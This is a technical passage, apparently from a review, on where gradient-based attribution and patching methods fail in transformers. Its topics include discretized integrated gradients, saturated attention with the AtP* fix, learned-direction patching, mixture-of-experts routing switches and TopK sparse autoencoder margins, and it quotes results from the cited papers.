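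The DIG method starts at the input word and works toward the baseline, which is the padding token. At each step it looks up the nearest neighbors of the current word and selects one as an anchor. It then adjusts the anchor so that every coordinate lies between those of the word and the baseline, which allows a sum to approximate the integral. Suppose the word is at (1, 0), the baseline is at (0, 1), the anchor is at (0.7, −0.2) and the path has 10 points. The first coordinate is already between 0 and 1, so it stays at 0.7. The second is outside that range, so the method replaces it with the word's second coordinate moved a tenth of the way to the baseline, which is 0.1. The path then passes through (0.7, 0.1), a point near a real word but not at one. The search continues from the anchor.

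There are two rules for choosing the anchor. The Greedy rule takes the neighbor that needs the smallest adjustment, and the MaxCount rule takes the one with the most coordinates already in range.

On short film reviews with the model DistilBERT, the Greedy version lowered the word-approximation error from 0.344 to 0.229. Comprehensiveness rose from 0.248 to 0.310, and sufficiency improved from 0.275 to 0.237. Sanyal and Ren report gains in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, but staying closer to real words does not guarantee better attributions. In the exception, RoBERTa on longer IMDB reviews, the error fell from 0.708 to 0.484 but comprehensiveness also fell, from 0.226 to 0.198.

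Sinha Roy and Kundu point out that a path from neighbor to neighbor can stray far from the straight line and have very uneven steps. Their variant, UDIG, first places evenly spaced points on the straight line, then finds an anchor near each point and adjusts the anchor as before. It also uses the mask token instead of the padding token as the baseline. The table gives their results on three sets of film reviews. The completeness error is the median gap between the sum of the attributions and F(X) − F(B), as a percentage of F(X) − F(B).

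| Model and dataset | Comprehensiveness, IG | DIG | UDIG | Completeness error, DIG | UDIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, SST2 | 0.248 | 0.301 | 0.389 | 33% | 25% |
| BERT, SST2 | 0.237 | 0.293 | 0.293 | 44% | 26% |
| DistilBERT, IMDB | 0.209 | 0.218 | 0.365 | 30% | 20% |
| BERT, IMDB | 0.145 | 0.141 | 0.191 | 110% | 15% |
| DistilBERT, Rotten Tomatoes | 0.208 | 0.245 | 0.273 | 35% | 31% |
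| BERT, Rotten Tomatoes | 0.250 | 0.233 | 0.280 | 72% | 26% |

DIG shows less of an advantage here than it did originally. For BERT on IMDB, Sanyal and Ren reported a rise from 0.107 to 0.221 with the Greedy rule, but Sinha Roy and Kundu found no gain using a different sample of reviews. UDIG does better, but it changes both the path and the baseline, so the table doesn't show how much each contributes.

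The completeness errors are large because a sum over a few long steps between anchors approximates the integral poorly. The method reduces the error by adding the midpoint between each pair of neighboring points, but a midpoint between two words is generally not near a real word.

*Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) raises the more basic objection that DIG can move each coordinate to a valid genotype value and still produce a combination that no person in the data has. The same applies to text, where each point may be close to some word while the words together don't form a sentence.

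Both repairs also require more computation than the straight line because they search the vocabulary for neighbors, and UDIG is the slower of the two. Aghababaei and colleagues left DIG out of their comparison because of its heavy computation and its lack of consistent gains on RoBERTa. They tested sequential integrated gradients, which moves one word at a time from the mask token and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. It took 4.66 seconds per text instead of 0.45 and improved only comprehensiveness, on texts of up to about 10 tokens. The 2026 studies of Phi-3 and of the diffusion model both use the straight line.

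### Changes too small to reach another token

A gradient describes the model's response to very small changes in an embedding, and such changes may not correspond to any change in the text. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in Llama 3.2 3B in *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*. They moved each input's embeddings a small distance in a direction that increases the model's error, then matched every altered vector to the nearest token by cosine similarity. On all six tasks, the nearest token was the original one at every position. The smallest gap in similarity between the original token and the next candidate was 0.073.

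The reported shift is the size of the change to the input embeddings, so it does not measure how far later layers moved. But in a separate test with the same type of perturbation, the average score of a model trained on the six tasks in sequence fell from 53.2 to 32.3. The altered embeddings would convert back to the same text, and nobody could cause that drop by typing a different prompt. High sensitivity to changes in an embedding is therefore weak evidence that the model is sensitive to the choice of word.

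### Estimating the effect of swapping a token

To find the effect of replacing a token with embedding e by one with embedding e′, a researcher can rerun the model with the new token or apply attribution patching at the embedding layer, which gives the estimate ∇F(e) · (e′ − e). The distance to another token's embedding is much larger than the changes for which the gradient is reliable. The estimate is also linear in e′ − e, so if two candidate tokens lie at e + u and e − u, their estimated effects are equal and opposite. Both swaps may actually lower the score F, for instance if the original word was the only one that made sense.

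Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, use the estimate to divide a reward among the tokens of a reasoning step. They define a token's influence as how much the reward falls when a padding token replaces it. They consider the estimates potentially "noisy or imprecise", so they give every token the reward of the whole step and use the estimates only to distribute an additional amount. Using the estimates' signs worked less well than using only their sizes, although Wu and colleagues suggest this was because positive and negative terms were imbalanced. Adding these rewards raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on seven mathematics benchmarks from 48.0 to 53.8. As with the straight-through estimator, success in training does not show that the individual estimates are accurate.

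The estimate's main advantage is that it covers every possible swap at once. *Make Text Unlearnable* (2023) scores all candidate words at all positions with a single matrix multiplication, and acknowledges the approximation errors. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey, describes a search that uses these scores to shortlist swaps, then runs the model on each one and keeps the swap with the best measured effect. The reported effect is therefore exact, but the search can miss a better swap whose gradient score was too low for the shortlist.

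*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) uses no gradients. It replaces a token with one of its nearest neighbors in the embedding space, so every input still consists of real tokens. It then samples several outputs from the original and altered prompts and tests statistically whether the two sets differ in meaning. Because a near neighbor often has a similar meaning, the result measures sensitivity to a small change in wording rather than the effect of losing the word.

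### Deleting and masking words

Removing a word to test its importance raises the same concern as altering an image's pixels, because the change in output combines the effect of losing information with the effect of giving the model a strange input. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) raised this problem for removal tests in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. It therefore affects the evidence for DIG and UDIG, since a method can score well by selecting words whose removal changes the output because the input has become strange.

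A model's reaction to strange inputs can be systematic. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, compare how often a classifier predicts each class on intact inputs and on inputs with random parts removed. Neutral removal would leave these frequencies unchanged, so they measure bias as the KL divergence between them. Their tests include Llama-3.1-8B on medical questions, with a placeholder string in place of the removed words. To correct the bias, they fit a linear transformation of the model's output scores, z → Wz + b, so that predictions on damaged inputs match those on intact ones. On chest X-rays, this reduced the bias from 0.170 to 0.009. The transformation can remove a general lean toward one class, but it has no access to the input and cannot separate the effect of losing a particular word from the effect of the input's strangeness.

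Papers disagree on whether a mask token avoids the problem. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) treats masking as free of such artifacts in large language models. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, exclude it for models that generate one token at a time because it produces degenerate outputs. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), masking lowered the comprehensiveness of one attribution method from 0.664 to 0.598 and worsened its sufficiency from 0.260 to 0.383, compared with another way of removing words. The better attribution methods still outperformed the others, so comparisons between methods may be more robust than the scores themselves.

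Basu and Chakraborty control for the strangeness of altered text by comparing each explanation with 50 random token sets of the same size. They keep the top 20% of tokens, remove the rest, and count how often the explanation preserves more of the prediction than a random set does. They run the test both by deleting the other tokens and by replacing them with tokens from other texts. In their example, an explanation of a positive review selects "gorgeous" and "seductive". It beats 92% of random sets when the other words are deleted, but 68% when they are replaced with unrelated words.

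Across seven language models and four tasks, the choice between deletion and replacement changed the conclusion about attention-based explanations in 5 of 28 cases. For Llama-3.2 on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the win rate fell from 86.4% with deletion to 42.6% with replacement, which is worse than chance. For Qwen on the same task, the rates were 77.3% and 77.5%, which is much stronger evidence that the explanation identified words the model relies on. With deletion, 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and attribution method did worse than random tokens. Most of these used gradient-based methods, which often ranked function words at the start of a sentence highest.

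## Attention concentrated on one position

An attention head with softmax weights never makes an exact choice, but it can come so close that its gradient is almost as uninformative as that of a rounding step. If position j has the attention score uⱼ, its weight is

wⱼ = exp(uⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(uₖ/τ),

where the temperature τ is normally 1. Lowering τ has the same effect as moving the scores further apart. As τ approaches 0, the weight of the highest-scoring position approaches 1 and the other weights approach 0. The limit is hard attention, or an argmax, in which the head takes its value from the highest-scoring position alone.

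When two positions have scores of 10 and 0, as before, the second position's weight and the derivative of that weight with respect to the second score are both about 0.000045. The table shows the effect of changing the second score while the first stays at 10.

| Second score | True change in its weight | Linear estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.007 | 0.0002 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.50 | 0.0005 |
| 0 to 12 | 0.88 | 0.0005 |
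| 12 to 0 | −0.88 | −1.26 |

Raising the score by 12 lifts the weight to about 0.88, roughly 1,600 times the change that the gradient predicts. In the opposite direction, the gradient's estimate is too large and would make the weight negative. The underestimate is more serious because it can keep a component off the shortlist that researchers check with real patches.

A weight of α becomes large only when its score rises by about log(1/α), which is 10 in this example. This distance acts like the margin of a discrete choice, but the weight changes over several units of score instead of jumping, so integrated gradients can measure the change. Averaging the gradient at ten evenly spaced scores between 0 and 12 gives a change of 0.89, whereas a second-order correction at the starting point gives only 0.004.

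### Recomputing the softmax exactly

Kramár and colleagues identified saturated attention as a cause of false negatives in attribution patching, which are components with a large true effect but a small estimated one. They treated the query, key, value and output of each head at each position as separate components. In one example, they patched activations from "City: Beijing, Country: China" into "City: Barcelona, Country: Spain" in Pythia-12B. Many of the false negatives were queries and keys whose replacement changed the attention weights substantially.

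Their repair is part of an improved method called AtP*. It calculates the new attention weights exactly and uses a gradient only for the computation that follows. Let w be the head's weights in the clean run, and let w′ be the weights that result from combining the corrupted run's query with the clean run's keys. The estimated effect of patching the query on the score M is

(w′ − w) · ∂M/∂w.

In the example, this multiplies the true change of 0.88 by the derivative of the output with respect to the weight. The estimate can still be wrong if later layers respond nonlinearly.

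Repairing the keys takes more computation because each key affects the weights of every later query. Recomputing all of them separately takes operations proportional to T³ for a prompt of T tokens. Kramár and colleagues reduce this to T² by using the fact that changing one score leaves the other weights in the same proportions to each other. The log odds of the changed weight, log(w/(1 − w)), rise by exactly the change in score. In the example, the log odds rise from −10 to 2, which corresponds to a weight of 0.88. The repairs for queries and keys together take less compute than two forward passes.

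Kramár and colleagues report "a major impact on reducing the false negative rate", which they show in plots of true rank against estimated rank rather than as a percentage. On the Barcelona prompt, the softmax repair produced most of the improvement and GradDrop produced the rest. GradDrop addresses a different error, which can occur when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. A small error in either effect can then make the estimated total far too small. GradDrop repeats the estimate once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values. Kramár and colleagues recommend both repairs for a single pair of prompts, but only the softmax repair for attention components averaged over many prompts, since cancellation varies from prompt to prompt.

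These tests used Pythia models and measured how well the method ranks components, not whether the estimated effect sizes are correct. AtP* performed notably worse on the names task when the patches went from the clean run into the corrupted one, and Kramár and colleagues could not satisfactorily explain why.

It is unclear how much of attribution patching's overall error comes from softmax. Zhang and colleagues found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in GPT-2. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tested another possible source of error, layer normalization, which rescales the residual stream before each component uses it. Attribution patching was no more accurate in a version of GPT-2 Small without layer normalization. This suggests that the error comes from the remaining nonlinear steps, of which softmax is only one.

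### Attention spread over similar positions

A score can also have a small gradient when no single position dominates. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, derive the gradient of an output M with respect to one attention score:

∂M/∂uⱼ = wⱼ Σₖ wₖ(gⱼ − gₖ),

where gₖ is the derivative of M with respect to the weight on position k. Saturated attention makes this small because either wⱼ or every other weight is close to zero. But the gradient is also small if all the positions with substantial weight contribute the same thing, so that gⱼ and gₖ are equal.

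In an example from the paper that introduces GIM, three positions have attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0. Removing either of the first two scores moves its weight to the other, and the output stays at 1. Removing both moves the weight to the third position, and the output falls to 0. Recomputing the softmax exactly does not help, because the true effect of changing either score alone is also zero. GIM corrects for this effect, which is called attention self-repair.

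Edin and colleagues looked for it among the top 1% of attention weights, ranked by estimated importance. They counted a case if at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and their contributions were nearly equal. They found cases in every input, with averages from 65 to 1,200 per input across models and datasets. These counts depend on the thresholds.

GIM estimates the joint effect of changing several scores. It leaves the forward pass unchanged but recomputes the softmax at a temperature of 2 for the backward pass. For example, weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01 become 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066, which gives the third position enough weight for its different value to affect the gradient. When attention is saturated, GIM is a poor substitute for exact recomputation. With scores of 10 and 0, it would raise the estimated effect of the 12-point change from 0.0005 to at most 0.08, still far below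 the exact effect of 0.88.

GIM averaged 2.13 on a benchmark for finding the connections responsible for a behavior, where higher scores are better. Ordinary attribution patching of connections averaged 0.93, and the best version with integrated gradients averaged 1.56. On a second measure, which ignores the signs of the attributions, GIM was about equal to integrated gradients.

The benchmark result is weak evidence for the softmax change because GIM also holds the scale of layer normalization fixed and halves gradients at multiplications. Edin and colleagues removed these changes one at a time when attributing answers to input words. On yes/no questions with Gemma-2 2B, comprehensiveness fell from 0.59 to 0.53 without the softmax change, to 0.37 without the fixed normalization scale and to 0.09 without the halving. In four other models, removing the softmax change altered comprehensiveness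 by at most 0.05 and sometimes raised it, though sufficiency became slightly worse in all five models.

Whether a joint effect is the right quantity to measure depends on the intervention. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that GIM assumes every patch changes all the interacting scores, an assumption that may be false.

### Learned directions that raise a small weight

Some methods learn which part of an activation to patch. In its simplest form, distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a unit vector d so that copying only the activation's component along d from one run into another changes the model's answer. If the activations in the two runs differ by δ, this patch adds d(d · δ), while patching the whole activation adds δ.

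The part can have a larger effect than the whole. Let v be the gradient of an attention score with respect to the activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, show that, to first order, a whole-activation patch changes the score by v · δ, while a patch along d changes it by (v · d)(d · δ). The best choice of d gives

½(v · δ + ‖v‖‖δ‖).

Suppose δ = (6, 0) and v = (0, 4). The score does not depend on the coordinate in which the runs differ, so patching the whole activation leaves it unchanged. Patching along the direction d = (1, 1)/√2 adds (3, 3) to the activation and raises the score by 12. In the two-position example, this raises the attention weight from 0.000045 to 0.88. The score rises because the patch changes the second coordinate, on which the two runs agree, so the resulting activation occurs in neither run.

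In an example from Tanyel and Ayvaz, Qwen2.5-0.5B judges a movie review containing "I cherished it". They measure each effect as a fraction of the change in the answer when the entire input changes. At the verb in layer 10, patching the whole activation has an effect of 0.09, while patching the learned direction has an effect of 0.86. When they hold all later attention weights at their values from the unpatched run, the effect of the learned direction falls to 0.09.

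They repeated this at 18,221 sites in six models with up to 1 billion parameters, where a site is one part of a sentence at one layer. Patching the learned direction had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole activation at 16,489 of these sites. At 4,300 sites, patching the direction changed the answer even though patching the whole activation had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with one other part of the sentence. The next table gives the share of each summed effect that disappears when attention is frozen.

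| Effect | Share removed |
|---|---|
| Whole-activation patching | 10% |
| Learned direction | 39% |
| Excess of the learned direction over whole-activation patching | 58% |
| Learned direction at the 4,300 sites | 75% |

So at these 4,300 sites, a learned patch mostly measures a route through attention that the model was not using to carry the difference between the two inputs. The effects there are usually small, with a median of 0.04, but some are substantial, with one in ten at 0.43 or more.

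Freezing attention shows that an effect passes through changed attention weights, but not that those weights were nearly zero before the patch. The formula for the score also describes only the first layer that uses the patched activation, and in the movie review the attention rises mainly in a later layer. Across sites, a prediction based on the formula was no better than simple alternatives at identifying where the effect depends on attention. The share of the learned effect that freezing removed also varied by task. It was 57% to 72% on sentences where a word such as "ever" needs a "no" or where a phrase has moved from its usual place, but 16% to 26% on subject–verb agreement.

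The training objective explains much of the excess. DAS normally uses a cross-entropy loss, which keeps rewarding a larger effect until the model is almost certain of the new answer. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the effect of whole-activation patching, its effect was close to that target. They recommend reporting every learned effect next to the whole-activation effect at the same site, and repeating the measurement with attention frozen. This takes at most five patched forward passes per pair of inputs. Researchers disagree about whether the excess is an illusion or evidence of a latent mechanism, and the comparison does not settle it.

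### Models with hard attention

If a model uses a true argmax, the gradient with respect to queries and keys is zero almost everywhere, as it is for rounding. But the result is explicit, so a researcher can read which position the head selected, substitute another and run the rest of the model.

In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) trained small transformers in which each attention head attends to a single position. Each head has a table that matches every possible query value to one key value. The head attends to the nearest position with the matching value, or to the start of the sequence if there is none. Because these discrete choices provide no useful gradient, they trained the models with a noisy softmax instead and gradually lowered its temperature. They then replaced the softmax with an argmax and converted each model into an equivalent Python program.

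One model completes sequences such as "b3c4a3c", where the correct answer is 4 because 4 followed the earlier "c". Its first head copies the previous letter or number to each position. Its second head, at the final "c", selects the number whose copied value is also "c". Redirecting that head to the first 3 would make it copy 3 instead of 4. The head has only seven positions to select from, so a researcher could test every one.

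The earlier tool Tracr also produces transformers with known algorithms, by compiling programs that people write in the language RASP. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) describes Transformer Programs as working in the opposite direction, from a trained model to readable code. Neither approach can translate an arbitrary existing transformer into a program.

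Readable code can still be hard to understand. A model that sorts short sequences became a program of about 300 lines, in which one head attends to a 1 when filling early positions and a 4 when filling later ones. Friedman and colleagues tested their models on seven algorithmic tasks with at most 16 tokens. Accuracy exceeded 99% on five of them but was only 76% on listing tokens by frequency. The models did better than a standard transformer at recognizing names in news text, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 76.1 against 70.5. They did worse on most of the algorithmic tasks, by more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting, which had longer sequences and larger vocabularies. Friedman and colleagues mainly blame the difficulty of training discrete choices, because they could write a perfectly accurate program by hand for many of these tasks.

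## Expert routing and top-k feature selection

A mixture-of-experts layer makes a discrete choice, much as hard attention does, but it keeps k experts and mixes their outputs with continuous weights, so part of its gradient survives. A TopK sparse autoencoder applies the same rule to features. The router is part of the model, so selecting a different expert changes what the model computes. The autoencoder is a separate tool for describing the model's activations, so when it selects different features, the description changes abruptly, though the activation itself may have barely changed.

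### What a router's gradient leaves out

Let sⱼ be the router's score for expert j, Eⱼ(x) the expert's output, gⱼ its weight in the mixture and h the layer's combined output. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* derives the gradient of the training loss with respect to sⱼ, and the same formula applies to any output score M:

∂M/∂sⱼ = gⱼ ∇ₕM · (Eⱼ(x) − h) if expert j is selected, and 0 otherwise.

The formula does not include the outputs of unselected experts. Suppose a layer has three experts and runs the two with the highest scores. The scores are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.9, and the outputs, simplified to single numbers, are 4, 1 and 9. The selected experts have weights of 0.731 and 0.269, so the layer's output is 3.19. The derivative with respect to the third score is zero, but raising that score by 0.2 replaces the second expert with the third and raises the output to 5.45. Almost all of the increase is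 a jump that occurs when the third score reaches 1.0. The second and third scores are then equal, so the third expert takes over the second's weight and the output changes by 0.269 × (9 − 1) = 2.15. A switch therefore changes the output little if the two experts produce similar outputs or the weight is small.

A researcher has to run the unselected experts to find out what they would have done. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* does this for the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B on correct solutions to mathematics problems. For each token, it compares the router's set of eight experts with 32 other sets of eight, drawn from the 32 highest-scoring experts. The choice of set made almost no difference on 79% of tokens. On another 7%, where the alternative sets gave the actual next token an average probability of 50% or less, the router's set gave it 40.2% and the best set gave it 60.6%. Part of that gap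 arises because picking the best of 33 sets after seeing the answer favors lucky ones. But the router's set was best on only 0.8% of these tokens, while a set chosen at random would be best on about 3%.

### Integrated gradients with routing recomputed or frozen

The router may switch experts many times along the path from a baseline to the real input. Each switch can cause a jump in the output that the gradients do not capture, so integrated gradients loses completeness. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, measured this loss of completeness in OLMoE-1B-7B, which runs 8 of 64 experts in each layer. The model answered 60 factual questions in up to 16 tokens each. Nguyen attributed the logit of each generated token to the embeddings of the tokens before it, using a zero baseline.

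In one version, the router selected experts afresh at every point on the path. In the other, Nguyen stored the selection from the real input and reused it at every point, so only the mixing weights could change. The residual is the completeness error as a percentage of the actual change in the logit. With recomputed routing, the median residual was 56% with 20 points, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. With frozen routing, it fell from 37% with 50 points to 17% with 200. Freezing gave the lower residual on all 60 questions with 50 points and on 57 of them with 200.

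With enough points, the recomputed residual should settle at the net size of the jumps, but it was still moving up and down, so some of it must be ordinary numerical error. The frozen residual had not reached zero either. Nguyen saw the same general pattern in short trials with Qwen1.5-MoE and Mixtral, where the residuals also did not settle. The comparison shows that expert switching causes much of the failure, but it does not reliably measure the size of the jumps.

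The two versions also measure different effects. Free routing gives the total effect of a change in the deployed model, including any switch of experts, while frozen routing gives only the direct effect, which passes through the experts that ran on the original input. An ordinary gradient always measures the direct effect, because a small enough change switches no experts. Frozen routing is easier to analyze, but the frozen model is not the one deployed. It runs the real input's experts on the all-zero baseline, where the router might choose others, so its baseline output may differ from the deployed model's. The attributions would then account for a different total change in output.

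The residual only weakly predicts whether attributions rank tokens usefully. Nguyen ranked the tokens by their attributions and removed them in order. This ranking beat random orders for 91% of the generated tokens, and for 78% when tokens were added instead of removed. The residual's rank correlations with success in these tests were −0.26 and −0.22.

More broadly, Nguyen proposes that every attribution should come with a "contract" that states the score, what the researcher holds fixed, the output to explain, how the model generates it, and which features can receive attribution. The last item matters because a language model's earlier output is also part of its input. On 120 questions, the model's own generated tokens received 29% of the attribution and the question received 25%. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for concluding from such a result that the prompt mattered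 little. When Nguyen held the generated tokens fixed and attributed only to the prompt, about half of the five highest-ranked prompt tokens changed.

### Swapping one expert and following the switches

In *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) directly measured the effect of later switches in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma4-26B-A4B, which select 8 of 256 and 8 of 128 experts per layer, respectively. At the last position of a multiple-choice question, they replaced one active expert with an inactive one in two or three chosen layers and measured the change in the logit difference between the correct answer and its strongest competitor. Routing in the other layers was not fixed, and at least one of those layers switched experts in 91.5% of cases for Qwen and 83.5% for Gemma.

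Xu and colleagues estimated the same effects from derivatives by moving gradually from the old expert's output to the new one's and applying Zhang and Wang's second-order correction in five steps. They also ran the model while holding later selections at their original values. The table gives averages, in logit units, over 24 questions with 32 combinations of replacements each.

| Quantity | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
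|---|---|---|
| Size of the true effect, routing free | 0.108 | 0.401 |
| Size of the true effect, later experts fixed | 0.098 | 0.372 |
| Difference between the two effects | 0.058 | 0.123 |
| Error of the estimate, routing free | 0.055 | 0.122 |
| Error of the estimate, later experts fixed | 0.0002 | 0.0014 |

With later experts fixed, the estimate is nearly exact. The effects are still over 90% as large on average as with free routing, so smaller effects alone don't explain the low error. But an effect measured with fixed experts is a poor substitute for the real one. In Qwen the two differ by 0.058 on average, more than half the size of the real effect. The estimate's error with free routing is about as large as this difference, which suggests that the derivatives do not capture nearly all of the effect of switching experts. Taking 20 steps instead of 5 on a subset of the cases left the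 error for Qwen at 0.0569 and lowered it for Gemma only from 0.115 to 0.113.

Xu and colleagues correct for switches in expert selection by predicting them. From the unmodified run, they record every router's scores, the outputs of candidate experts (including inactive ones), and the derivatives of later router scores with respect to each expert's output. They use these to predict how a replacement shifts the next router's scores, apply the top-k rule to the shifted scores, add the output of any newly selected expert, and continue layer by layer. They then repeat the calculation with the original selections fixed and add the difference between the two results to a one-step second-order estimate. Across three sets of questions, this method reduced the error by 60% to 63% for Qwen and 22% to 47% for Gemma, relative to the five-step correction. It also found 79% of Qwen's five most influential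 combinations, up from 63%.

The method is not yet practical. Preparing the prediction for one prompt in Qwen took 67 seconds and the derivatives took another 44, while running the model on all 32 combinations took 2.3 seconds. The main results also use 32-bit arithmetic, and in earlier tests with a 16-bit format, the method lowered the error by only 6% for Qwen and 14% for Gemma. A researcher with a known list of replacements is better off making each one and rerunning the model.

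### Interventions on routing

Researchers can also steer a model by changing its router's scores and letting the top-k rule run again. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) tests a soft version, which adjusts an expert's score, and a hard version, which sets it to the highest or lowest score of any expert for that token. Switching an expert on is the stronger intervention because it takes one of only four or eight places, while switching one off removes one of many candidates. *Routes of Reasoning* (2026) also steers models this way. It recomputes both the selection and the weights after each edit, so the layer still receives a normal mixture of k experts.

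Changing a router score may not change which experts are selected, so the intervention needs a check. *RouteVerify* (2026) copies router scores from one example to another and records which experts then run. The selection changed in 63 of 64 cases for Gemma but in only 49 of 64 for GPT-OSS. In the other 15 GPT-OSS cases, any effect came from the mixing weights alone. Averaging over all 64 would therefore combine the effects of switching experts with those of reweighting them.

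Holding the routing fixed is appropriate for measuring an active expert's contribution. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (Lu, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) did this for factual prompts such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in". It added noise to the embeddings of the prompt's subject, then restored either a whole layer's clean output or only one expert's part of it. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, restoring expert 69 in layer 44 produced 51% of the recovery from restoring the whole layer. In Mixtral, restoring the expert selected in the same way worked less well than restoring the other active experts in its layer, but restoring the pair chosen by the router worked better than restoring random pairs. Restoring a layer can therefore work even when no single expert is responsible for the recovery.

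Lu and colleagues point out that these are effects under the observed routing, which may differ from what would happen if an expert were removed and the router chose a replacement. The noise may also have inflated the effects, as it did when Zhang and Nanda compared noise with word swapping.

*From Observation to Intervention* compares routing statistics, such as how often a router uses an expert, with the measured effect of removing experts in OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. None of the statistics reliably predicted which experts mattered.

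### Explaining why the router chose an expert

An expert's selection is a yes-or-no outcome with no useful derivative, but its distance from being selected is continuous. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) defines an expert's routing margin as its score minus the k-th highest score among the other experts, so the expert runs if the margin is positive. The method estimates how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributes to the margin by multiplying the feature's strength by the margin's gradient along the feature's direction. For each expert, it selects the features that contribute most when the expert runs and little when it does not. A language model then writes a description of the expert from examples of those features.

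Another model uses the description to predict whether the expert runs on new text. Predictions from the descriptions reached an F1 score of 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 for OLMoE, compared with 0.30 and 0.34 for predictions from lists of the tokens most often sent to each expert. Always predicting that the expert runs would score 0.26. The descriptions also suggest that not every expert has a single subject. One expert responded both to C and C++ preprocessor directives and to herbs and spices. In gpt-oss-20b, the 20 features that best predicted whether an expert would run fell into 11 of about 50 topic clusters on average, compared with 1 if each expert had one subject and about 17 if the features were random.

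The gradient of the margin is informative even where the gradient of the selection is not, but it still describes only a small change. Lasy and colleagues note that removing a feature also changes the other experts' scores and may change which of them sets the threshold, but their estimate does not include these effects.

Some methods divide a routing score exactly among earlier parts of the model. *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for ordinary models by tracing the router's input back through earlier components. *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (Javat and Kazakov, 2026) instead adds a small vector that only the routers read. Each layer adds an update to the vector, so the vector's contribution to the margin between two experts is exactly the sum of the updates' contributions.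 In the trained models, removing the vector changed the selected pair of experts in 88% of decisions in one model family and 70% in the other.

Gradients can predict the effect of an intervention better than an exact breakdown does. Javat and Kazakov removed individual updates, reran the model and measured how far the margin moved. The exact contributions had rank correlations of 0.37 and 0.82 with the measured effects in the two families, while the gradient multiplied by the update reached 0.77 and 0.89. The exact breakdown includes only what an update adds directly, whereas the gradient also includes the update's influence on later layers. Derivatives work well here because the target is the margin rather than the selection.

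### A jump in the measuring instrument

Let pⱼ be the score that a TopK autoencoder gives feature j before selection. The selected features, whose scores must also be positive, keep their scores as coefficients. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, defines a feature's margin as

μⱼ = pⱼ − max(θₖ₊₁, 0) if feature j is selected, and μⱼ = pⱼ − max(θₖ, 0) if it is not,

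where θₖ and θₖ₊₁ are the k-th and (k + 1)-th highest scores. The feature is selected when its margin is positive.

Suppose k = 2 and three features have scores of 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9. Their margins are 2.1, 0.1 and −0.1. An intervention earlier in the model lowers the second score by 0.2, to 2.8, so the third feature replaces the second.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient before | 5.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
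| Coefficient after | 5.0 | 0 | 2.9 |
| Predicted with the old selection | 5.0 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Predicted with a new selection | 5.0 | 0 | 2.9 |

The true change is (0, −3.0, 2.9), but the prediction that keeps the old selection is (0, −0.2, 0). The length of the error divided by the length of the true change is √16.25/√17.41, or about 0.97, compared with 1 for predicting no change.

Researchers often predict the effect of removing a feature without updating which features are selected. They place autoencoders at two successive layers and build an attribution graph, a table of derivatives Wⱼᵢ of each score j in the later layer with respect to each coefficient i in the earlier one. Removing a feature with coefficient uᵢ should then change each later score j by about −uᵢWⱼᵢ. What Li calls the standard graph adds these changes only to the scores of features that were already selected. Li's margin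 graph adds them to the scores of all features and then reapplies the top-k rule. Its predictions are exact if the model's computation between the two layers is linear along the intervention, because the predicted scores then equal the true ones.

On five public pairs of autoencoders for small Pythia models, removing one feature changed which features the next layer selected in 74% to 89% of cases. In those cases, the features that entered or left the selection accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in the coefficients. The coefficient of such a feature typically moved 6 to 10 times as far as its score. The next table shows the median relative error of each graph after an intervention removes a feature, halves it or weakens it by 10%.

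| Autoencoder pair | Removed, standard | Removed, margin | Halved, standard | Halved, margin | 10% weaker, standard | 10% weaker, margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layers 3 and 4 | 0.739 | 0.121 | 0.702 | 0.042 | 0.017 | 0.010 |
| Pythia-70M, layers 1 and 2 | 0.803 | 0.073 | 0.612 | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.010 |
| Pythia-70M, layers 4 and 5 | 0.784 | 0.106 | 0.780 | 0.036 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
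| Pythia-160M, layers 6 and 7 | 0.774 | 0.032 | 0.759 | 0.016 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| Pythia-70M (deduplicated data), layers 3 and 4 | 0.794 | 0.128 | 0.781 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.010 |
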